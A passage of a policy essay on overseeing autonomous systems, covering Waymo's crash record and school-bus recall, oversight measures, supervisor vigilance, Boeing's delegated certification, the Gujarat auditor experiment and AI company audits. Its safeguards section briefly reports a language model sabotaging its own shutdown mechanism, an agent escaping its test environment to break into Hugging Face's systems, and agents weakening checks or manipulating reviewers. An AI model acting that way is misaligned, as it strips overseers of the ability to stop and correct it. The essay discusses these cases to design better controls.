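| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Luck cannot plausibly explain a difference between 58 and three. Bias could explain some of it, since the figures for human drivers are estimates. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive and, in the last row, for injuries that people never reported to the police. Waymo did these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and other researchers can check.

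The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives the results by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies, which do not have to disclose comparable mileage.

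In these cities, an operator with nothing to lose is therefore driving more safely than people who could die in their own crashes. This is strong evidence against Taleb and Sandis's claim that personal exposure is necessary for safety. But Waymo's managers and owners have a lot to lose, as Cruise's closure must have reminded them. The record also covers a limited kind of driving. Waymo's cars use roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the human figures leave out freeways.

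### Why an update reopens the question

Waymo's 271 million miles combine the records of many software versions, and each new version may drive differently. One release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and Waymo had replaced it everywhere by mid-November. The fleet was then covering about 2 million miles a week, so that release drove perhaps 16 million miles. At human drivers' rate of deaths per mile, there was an 84% chance of no deaths over that distance, and at five times that rate the chance would still have been 42%.

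Serious injuries reveal a bad release sooner. Human drivers on comparable roads have about 0.21 fatal or serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the same arithmetic as before, a new release would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was no worse. The fleet can now drive that far in under four weeks, but passengers and bystanders bear the risk during that time.

Developers can still learn something from miles driven before an update, since most of the software may not have changed, but it is hard to know which behaviour the update has affected. They can run recorded situations through the new version in simulation and look for differences, though this finds only problems that arise in those situations.

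Licensing a human driver is simpler in that the licence covers one person, whose habits usually change slowly. Approval of driving software covers every copy, so a mistaken approval puts the same fault in thousands of cars, whereas a mistaken licence puts one dangerous driver on the road. But a regulator can afford to spend far more on examining a program that will drive thousands of cars than on one learner driver.

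The UK's Automated Vehicles Act provides for what Reed and colleagues call effectively a driving test for vehicles, but such a test would also have to cover much more than the human one. A driving examiner checks a few manoeuvres and reasonably assumes that a person who can do them will understand an unusual situation, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Software can perform every manoeuvre perfectly and still fail in a situation that no examiner would have thought to include.

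Penalties based on a count of offences also make little sense for a fleet. A person who keeps committing traffic offences eventually loses her licence. But a fleet that covers 4 million miles a week drives about as much as 15,000 ordinary Americans, and any group that large will commit offences every week. A regulator has to compare offence rates, preferably for each situation that could go wrong.

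### The school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its software had long included features to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. No part had broken, but the new prediction method interacted badly with those features. The software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on to clear the way.

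| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September 2025 | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph, then passes a bus |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 2025 | Waymo's engineers identify the cause |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a formal recall |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo passes a school bus in Austin, Texas |
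| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the update worked |

Detection was fairly quick. Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case, which had not led to a citation. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it inferred from one incident and the fleet's mileage that similar ones had probably already happened. Thousands of cars run the same program, so one violation is a reason to suspect all of them, whereas a police officer who sees one person pass a school bus learns almost nothing about other drivers.

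Waymo also made the repair quickly, updating the software in all 3,067 affected cars in less than two weeks without bringing any into a garage. Retraining that many human drivers would have taken much longer.

But the violations continued. The Austin school district recorded 19 during the 2025–2026 school year, according to a letter described by The Robot Report, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were going to and from school. An NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

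NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the January case, which happened differently. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The update had corrected one cause of the behaviour, but here a human error led to the same result.

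Five cars with human drivers aboard passed the same bus. A driver who passes a school bus is in little danger, because the child is the one who may be hit. Sharing the danger of a crash therefore does not protect third parties in a case like this, whether the driver is a person or software. Conscience and the threat of a fine restrain human drivers instead.

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA is examining took place after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet determined why the violations continued, but the case already shows that a regulator needs evidence that cars behave correctly after an update before it closes a file.

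### Seven measures for a system in service

Testing cannot find every fault in an autonomous operator in advance, so safeguards must limit the harm from those that remain. Seven measures would provide much of this protection. Each partly replaces one of the five functions that exposure to personal risk serves for a human operator.

| Measure | Function it partly replaces | How |
|---|---|---|
| Limited authority that widens with evidence | Motive | The company earns more only by showing that the system is safe |
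| Separate proposal and approval | Willingness to refuse | A different process can block an action |
| Records the operator cannot alter | Credible signal | Outsiders can check what happened |
| Reversible actions | Attention | Someone can still correct an error that the operator missed |
| A stop outside the operator | Willingness to refuse | A person or separate device can end the task |
| Incident reports | Attention | Near misses come to notice before a disaster |
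| Suspension by version | Removal of bad operators | Every faulty copy stops at once |
| **No measure** | **Motive, where nobody can check** | **The operator still has no stake of its own in an unforeseen situation** |

**Widening authority.** A company could start its autonomous cars on a few streets in good weather and add faster roads, rain and night driving as the results justify them. Evidence is often better measured in encounters with a particular situation than in miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars mishandle fewer than one in 1,000 construction zones, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, there is a 74% chance of seeing no mistakes in 300 encounters, even if the cars drove millions of miles between them.

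An autonomous operator's authority should shrink when evidence about its safety worsens. After Waymo's software drove cars into standing water, the company limited operations in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo could do this immediately because it owned the cars and controlled where they went.

DeBardeleben argues that the process proposing an action should not be its only reviewer, and calls his version of this separation "engineered heterogeneity". In his example, one AI component drafts a change to a failing physics simulation. A second examines the change and the diagnostic evidence behind it, and checks whether the change alters the scientific meaning of the result. A gate holds back sensitive changes for further approval. The component that carries out the change can work only in a restricted area. Later, an auditor reviews the whole sequence of actions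 for signs that the agent has gradually weakened the checks or gained more access.

The reviewer has to differ from the proposer in its task, information or design, because two copies of one model share blind spots. DeBardeleben also suggests rotating the roles among capable models so that their exchanges do not settle into a fixed pattern. He accepts that these measures can fail if the components rely on the same misleading information, or if a capable system learns to manipulate its reviewers.

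Review also blocks some harmless actions. Suppose an agent proposes one harmful action in every 1,000, and the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly blocks 2% of the others. The reviewer will block about 22 harmless actions for each harmful one it stops. That may be acceptable for deleting a hospital's records but unreasonable for renaming a file, so review should be required only where an error would be serious.

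A car about to hit someone has no time for several programs to compare results. The equivalent safeguard for cars is a simpler, separately built system that can brake independently of the main software. Uber had disabled emergency braking in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

An autonomous system's records should show what information it had, what it did and who authorised it. They should not rely on the system's own account of its reasons. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model asked to explain a decision will give a plausible answer, but that the answer need not reflect how it reached the decision. The company should not be able to edit the records, given how little Cruise at first told regulators about its crash.

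A software agent can schedule a payment for the next day, or move files to a folder instead of deleting them, so that mistakes can be undone, but nobody can undo a collision. A physical machine therefore needs a safe condition it can reach quickly. This is easier for a car, which can pull over, than for an aircraft. Even for a car, stopping can be the wrong choice. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over, and Waymo's cars shut down in San Francisco during a power cut. A command that stops a whole fleet should send the cars to places where they do not block ambulances.

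The shutdown mechanism has to be outside the software it controls. DeBardeleben recommends this for AI agents, and some tests of language models have shown why, since one model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism. A company can also shut down only the agents it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. A company can switch off its own agent in any of these settings, but if that agent has already passed a bad instruction to another firm's agent, only the other firm may be able to stop what follows.

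Waymo's recall for its school-bus fault covered releases from 20 August until 5 November 2025, so the fault had a clear beginning and end. A regulator could suspend such a release and let the cars return to the previous one. In this case, that should have ended the early restarts at school buses within days, though it would also have removed any improvements in the newer release. The regulator must know which version each car is running and receive reports of near misses as well as crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, so a regulator that counted only crashes would have missed it.

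As the bottom row of the table shows, none of these measures gives software the reason to hold back that a scientist has when she could lose her job. Designers can reduce the number of situations in which nobody is checking, but they cannot foresee all of them. How well the checkers perform is a separate problem.

### California, the United Nations and Utah

California has used the first of these measures against Waymo, with mixed results. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in May 2026 after its robotaxis drove into freeway construction zones. It recalled about 3,800 cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another construction zone. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

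California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. It must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes while the fix was still in development (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

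This penalty is better targeted than the suspension that helped end Cruise's business. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets, where its record is good, and it has a strong commercial reason to fix the fault. The weak point was the July return. Whatever evidence supported it did not show the cars could handle construction zones, and the same problem came back within four months.

US federal oversight happens mostly after vehicles are on the road. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates defects once the vehicles are in use. Countries that apply United Nations vehicle regulations instead require an authority to approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and they generally accept one another's approvals.

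UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver sits ready to take over. The approval authority tests the car and examines the manufacturer's safety processes. The car must record when the system is on and when it asks the driver to take over. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must watch for safety problems and report serious ones. If an update affects anything the approval covers, the manufacturer must get the approval extended.

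The regulation at first limited these systems to 60 km/h and from 2023 allowed up to 130 km/h. Very few cars had used such systems by then, so regulators must have based the higher limit mainly on analysis and tests rather than on experience from service. In January 2026, a UN working group approved the draft of a broader regulation that also covers cars with no driver. It would require manufacturers to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, and to monitor the system in service.

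Approval in advance might not have caught the school-bus fault. Waymo's engineers presumably did not expect that changing how the software predicted other road users' movements would make cars pass school buses, and a manufacturer can warn an authority only about effects it suspects. The UN approach is stronger on records and updates, while the US approach has let companies collect more evidence than any test track could provide. Regulators could combine the two by requiring an audit before release and evidence afterwards that each repair has worked.

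In January 2026, Utah began a trial of a similar arrangement in medicine. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes drugs such as opioid painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may act alone in that class. The company obtained malpractice insurance that covers the system's decisions.

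The early review is a good example of expanding a system's authority as evidence accumulates, but 250 cases can rule out only fairly common errors. If doctors find no mistakes in 250 renewals, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 mistakes. Most would probably be minor, but a dangerous error that occurs once in 5,000 renewals has a 95% chance of not appearing in the review. Random checks should therefore continue after the first 250 cases, and the 250-case review should start again if the company changes the model.

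The insurance pays patients who can prove that a mistake harmed them. The reviewed cases could also help the insurer base its premium on how well the system performs. A doctor who renewed prescriptions carelessly could lose her licence in every state, but Utah can end Doctronic's permission only within Utah.

### Is this just reliability engineering?

Engineers have used separate approval, tamper-proof records and emergency stops for decades. DeBardeleben mostly accepts the objection that he is only renaming the ordinary safety practices of a computing centre. He writes that permissions should be narrow and "logs should be boring". But he argues that when software chooses the actions, the company exercises its responsibility through these controls, before an action takes effect.

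For a robotaxi, the objection is largely correct. Railways and airlines already restrict new equipment, investigate near misses and ground faulty models. A regulator that applied those practices consistently would have asked for proof that the school-bus update worked, regardless of its views on accountability.

The traditional methods need some changes. The failure-rate calculations used to certify aircraft do not cover design mistakes such as the school-bus fault. General-purpose agents are harder still because, unlike a valve, an AI agent may search for a way around its safety catch if the catch prevents it from finishing a task. The agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems first escaped the test environment meant to contain it. Controls have to withstand an agent that can find their weaknesses, so the work is closer to computer security than to maintaining machinery.

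### What slower deployment costs

Caution also causes injuries if the new operator is safer than the one it would replace. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, a rule that delayed a second, equally large and safe fleet by a year would lead to about 46 serious-injury crashes that the fleet could have prevented.

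That estimate assumes each robotaxi mile replaces a mile that someone would have driven on similar roads. Some passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home, so the real benefit is probably smaller. The estimate also assumes the second fleet would be as safe as Waymo's, but another company's cars might be less safe.

The benefit lost to a delay depends on what a regulator delays. Keeping Waymo off all roads would give up a large and well-measured benefit. Nobody has measured the benefit lost to the freeway ban, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Keeping the cars away from schools for a couple of hours a day, as Austin's school district asked, would have given up little and removed most of the danger to children boarding buses. Narrow restrictions on the activity in doubt are therefore usually better than a general slowdown.

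Slow approval of updates also does harm, because many updates repair faults. If a month's review had delayed Waymo's November correction, its cars would have passed more school buses in the meantime. A regulator could let companies install urgent repairs immediately and examine them afterwards, but require evidence in advance for updates that let cars do something new. Companies would then be tempted to describe new features as repairs, so the regulator would need to check a sample of the claimed repairs.

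Nobody can yet do this calculation for most other AI operators. Waymo can compare its record over hundreds of millions of miles with a human accident rate. But a company that puts an AI agent in charge of a computer network seldom knows how often its human administrators made serious mistakes, so it can't say how many mistakes delaying the agent would allow or prevent. It could start by recording the errors its administrators make now.

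## What keeps supervisors and auditors careful?

When software operates a system, safety depends on the people who supervise and approve it. A supervisor in a control room, an inspector at a factory and an auditor at an AI company would all be physically unharmed by a disaster they failed to prevent. Like air traffic controllers, they could still lose their jobs and reputations. But controllers are busy directing aircraft, and radar records their mistakes. A supervisor of reliable software may wait weeks for something to go wrong, and an auditor's mistake may never be discovered.

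### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

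Reliable automation makes supervisors less careful because they come to trust it. In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while a program corrected engine faults. The volunteers had to step in when the program missed a fault. They caught about 82% of the missed faults when the program's reliability varied, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. They did far better when watching the engine was their only task.

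That program missed at least one fault in eight, so the volunteers had regular reminders that it could fail. By contrast, researchers led by Trent Victor of Volvo had 76 drivers on a test track supervise a car that steered itself almost perfectly, until it headed for a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits. They apparently expected the car to avoid it. They were also riding in the car, which gave them a personal reason to be careful, though they may have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt.

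A camera that checks whether a supervisor is looking at the road would not have flagged those 21 drivers. Airports have a better way to check luggage screeners. Their X-ray systems sometimes add an image of a gun or bomb to the scan of a real bag and record whether the screener notices. Companies could do the same with recorded or simulated failures of their vehicles. A supervisor who meets a fake emergency every hour has a reason to keep expecting one, and her employer learns how many she misses.

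### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people monitor simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated cars, for 15 minutes each. Video feeds from the cars appeared on one large screen, and the cars often stopped for about 20 seconds. Participants had to decide whether a stopped car was stuck and needed a remote driver. A timer showed how long the car had been stationary, and a text message gave the reason.

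Participants mostly accepted the car's assessment. They intervened 92% of the time when the message requested help, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it didn't. Relying on the car's assessment is efficient if the software detects when the car needs help. It would have done little to stop the Waymos that drove past school buses in autumn 2025, because their software had calculated that they should proceed.

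The border of a car's video feed normally turned amber after the car had been stationary for ten seconds. When Bogg and Birrell left out this signal, people intervened more often, whether or not the car needed it. The researchers had expected them to miss more of the cars that needed help. People also intervened more the longer a car stood still, and over half of their unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. The amber signal prevented needless interventions and some useful ones, apparently because it reassured people that the software had noticed the delay.

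These supervisors were busy because each car produced a situation designed to prompt an intervention about once every ten minutes, so a person with nine cars faced one about every 67 seconds. Someone watching nine very reliable cars would instead have Mackworth's problem of staying alert when little happens. A company can keep her occupied by giving her more cars, but then several may require intervention at the same time.

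If each car needs help for a share u of the time, one assistant can serve at most 1/u cars, even if she never rests. Cruise said in 2023 that its robotaxis used remote help 2% to 4% of the time, and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3%, the limit is 33 cars. The table shows how often at least two cars would need a lone assistant at the same moment, if cars needed help independently of one another.

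| Cars per person | Time with two or more cars needing help |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 33 | 26% |

Assistants are less likely to be overwhelmed when they share the work. If ten assistants jointly covered 200 cars, still an average of 20 each, they would be too few only about 4% of the time. But cars do not always need help independently. Many Waymos requested help at once when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights.

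How many vehicles one supervisor can safely oversee depends on what each vehicle can do while it waits for a response. A car that has pulled over can usually wait a minute, but a drone running out of power may not be able to. A regulator could set a maximum time for answering requests and a minimum score on planted failures, instead of one ratio for every kind of vehicle. This would suit the proposed Part 108, under which one supervisor could oversee a whole drone fleet in some operations.

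### Blaming someone who could not have acted

Suppose a supervisor looks at nine screens in turn, for two seconds each, so that she returns to each screen every 18 seconds. If an emergency develops and ends in a crash within five seconds, she has a 61% chance of missing it entirely. Even if she sees it, she may have only a second or two to understand it and respond.

Threatening her with prosecution would not change this. In the model of care, however severe the penalty, she gains nothing from extra care that cannot lower the chance of an accident. She might instead stop cars at the slightest doubt, much as doctors order unnecessary scans, and a stopped car can block an ambulance. The threat might also lead her to refuse the job, which would help if it forced the company to hire more supervisors, but the company might just find someone who needed the money more.

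Blaming the supervisor can make the public less safe. If she serves as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little control over, the company has less reason to pay for a second supervisor or a better alarm. Penalties make more sense for things she controls, such as watching a film on duty or falsifying a log.

Courts could ask whether an attentive person with the same screens and the same few seconds to react would have prevented the crash. Accident investigators already run similar tests. After an airliner lost both engines over New York in 2009 and landed in the Hudson River, the NTSB had pilots repeat the flight in a simulator. Those who turned back immediately often reached a runway. One pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem, and crashed. If most attentive supervisors fail such a test, the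 company responsible for the system set an unrealistic task and should be held responsible for the crash.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that ending this practice would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The arrangement also uses the people who understand the design best, but the manufacturer still pays them.

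About 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to do certification work on the FAA's behalf while the agency was approving the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The delegated work included the safety assessment of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input.

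MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, was first designed to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, but Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees during development. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. One faulty sensor could set MCAS off. This happened in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

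The employees who approved Boeing's work could damage their careers by missing a fault, but objecting could damage them sooner. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A missed fault might not come to light for years, and investigators might never trace it to one person. Prosecutors charged only one person, a Boeing pilot accused of misleading the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

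Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and give that employee an adviser at the agency. It can fine a company that interferes with these employees. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about important changes to flight controls, and the agency must check their assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates the most critical new features.

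The conflict remains under the new terms because Boeing still pays these employees. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that a reorganisation at Boeing had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is laid off first.

Government inspectors can miss faults too. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. FAA staff had cleared the plane, since the agency had taken over issuing the final airworthiness certificate for every 737 MAX after two earlier 737 MAX crashes. The FAA staff had no financial reason to overlook the missing bolts, but the bolts belonged behind an interior wall where nobody inspecting the finished cabin could see them. Independent inspectors also need to check the work while faults are still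 visible.

In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. If both groups record the faults they find, the FAA could learn whether Boeing's employees detect fewer than its inspectors do.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from an environmental audit scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollutants, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

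Auditors under the scheme needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, and the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that appeared subject to the scheme and randomly assigned about half to new rules. The table compares the two systems.

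| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A common pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
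| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

To check how honest auditors were under the usual system, the researchers sent the same colleges to some of its factories near the end of the second year. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

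The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new system than among those under the usual one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the difference in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. Several extremely dirty factories under the usual system account for part of the overall difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the difference. The researchers considered those readings genuine because the factories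 had long records of violations.

The number of factories meeting the legal limits hardly rose, because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off power and water in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so they made few reductions.

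Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus helped. But the bonus alone probably did not make honesty profitable. Travel, sampling and testing cost about 26,000 rupees, while the highest payment was only 17,500 rupees more than the lowest. The auditors may also have feared losing their certificates or future work once someone was checking them.

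The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300.

None of these auditors were exposed to the danger they measured. They became much more honest once the factory could no longer dismiss them and someone else repeated their work. Auditors therefore do not need to be in personal danger to be careful, at least where a second person can take the same measurement.

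### Who will audit the AI companies?

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House in September. To carry it out, they have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test.

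Illinois's governor signed an AI safety law in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

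Some of the details below come from Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate first passed.

| | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The AI company | The AI company |
| Who pays? | The AI company | The AI company, but the fee cannot depend on the result |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | A committee of the company's own board oversees the reports | State officials receive the report, but nobody has to repeat the tests |
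| What does the auditor lose by being wrong? | Nothing under the accord | Nothing under the law, which fines only the developer |

Both schemes keep the main features of Gujarat's failed system. Illinois forbids a company to pay more for a favourable result, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor that wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. The Senate's version also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. It is unclear whether that would cover an auditor that sells other services jointly with the company it audits.

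Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first outside evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that an outside evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and is discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

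The arrangement has one advantage over Gujarat's. Accenture's staff would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training and question the people doing it. An inspector with similar access to Boeing's factory might have noticed the missing bolts before the wall covered them.

Auditors also need employees who will talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC article, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The Senate's version of the Illinois law protects certain employees who report dangers to officials or responsible colleagues, but it does not list auditors among the people they may tell.

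Duflo and colleagues doubt that concern for reputation is enough to keep auditors careful without oversight, though they accept that it may work better in markets with a few large auditors than it did in Gujarat. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had a great deal to lose, but it still approved the misleading accounts of one client, the energy company Enron. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen collapsed in 2002. Congress then restricted such extra work and created a board that inspects auditors of public companies and can fine or ban them, but AI auditors have no equivalent.

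### Applying Gujarat's lessons

Illinois could change who chooses and pays auditors with few new arrangements. The law already lets the state charge large developers fees, divided among them, to cover the cost of administering it. The legislature could have the state collect the auditors' pay the same way and have the emergency agency assign them. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so the agency would have few to choose from. Learning a company's systems also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where starting with a new client is expensive.

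Checking the auditors of AI models would be harder than it was in Gujarat, where the colleges could measure the same pollutant in the same place a few days later. Two competent teams may test the same AI model and disagree about how dangerous it is, because there is no agreed way to measure this and the model may behave differently from one run to the next. But a second team could repeat specific tests on a saved copy of the model and confirm that the auditor read the records it claimed to have read.

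Planted faults are another way to check auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to secretly change what an auditor is supposed to observe and see whether the auditor reports it. A regulator could arrange for a developer to add a known flaw to a test copy of a model, or remove a required safeguard from it, without telling the auditor, much as fake bombs are used to test luggage screeners. This would mainly test whether auditors find the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of.

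The auditor would also need something to lose. By the same calculation as for an agent's deposit, an auditor who could save $1 million by skipping tests and had a 20% chance of getting caught would need more than $5 million at stake. The state could withhold part of the fee until a second team had checked the work, or ban careless auditors from future contracts.

Even an honest report needs a regulator willing and able to act on it. In Illinois, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a large developer might respond like the Gujarat factories that were slightly over the pollution limit. A published report could still alarm customers and insurers. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own safety plan, so a developer could pass by following a weak one. In Gujarat, public authorities set the limits that factories had to meet.
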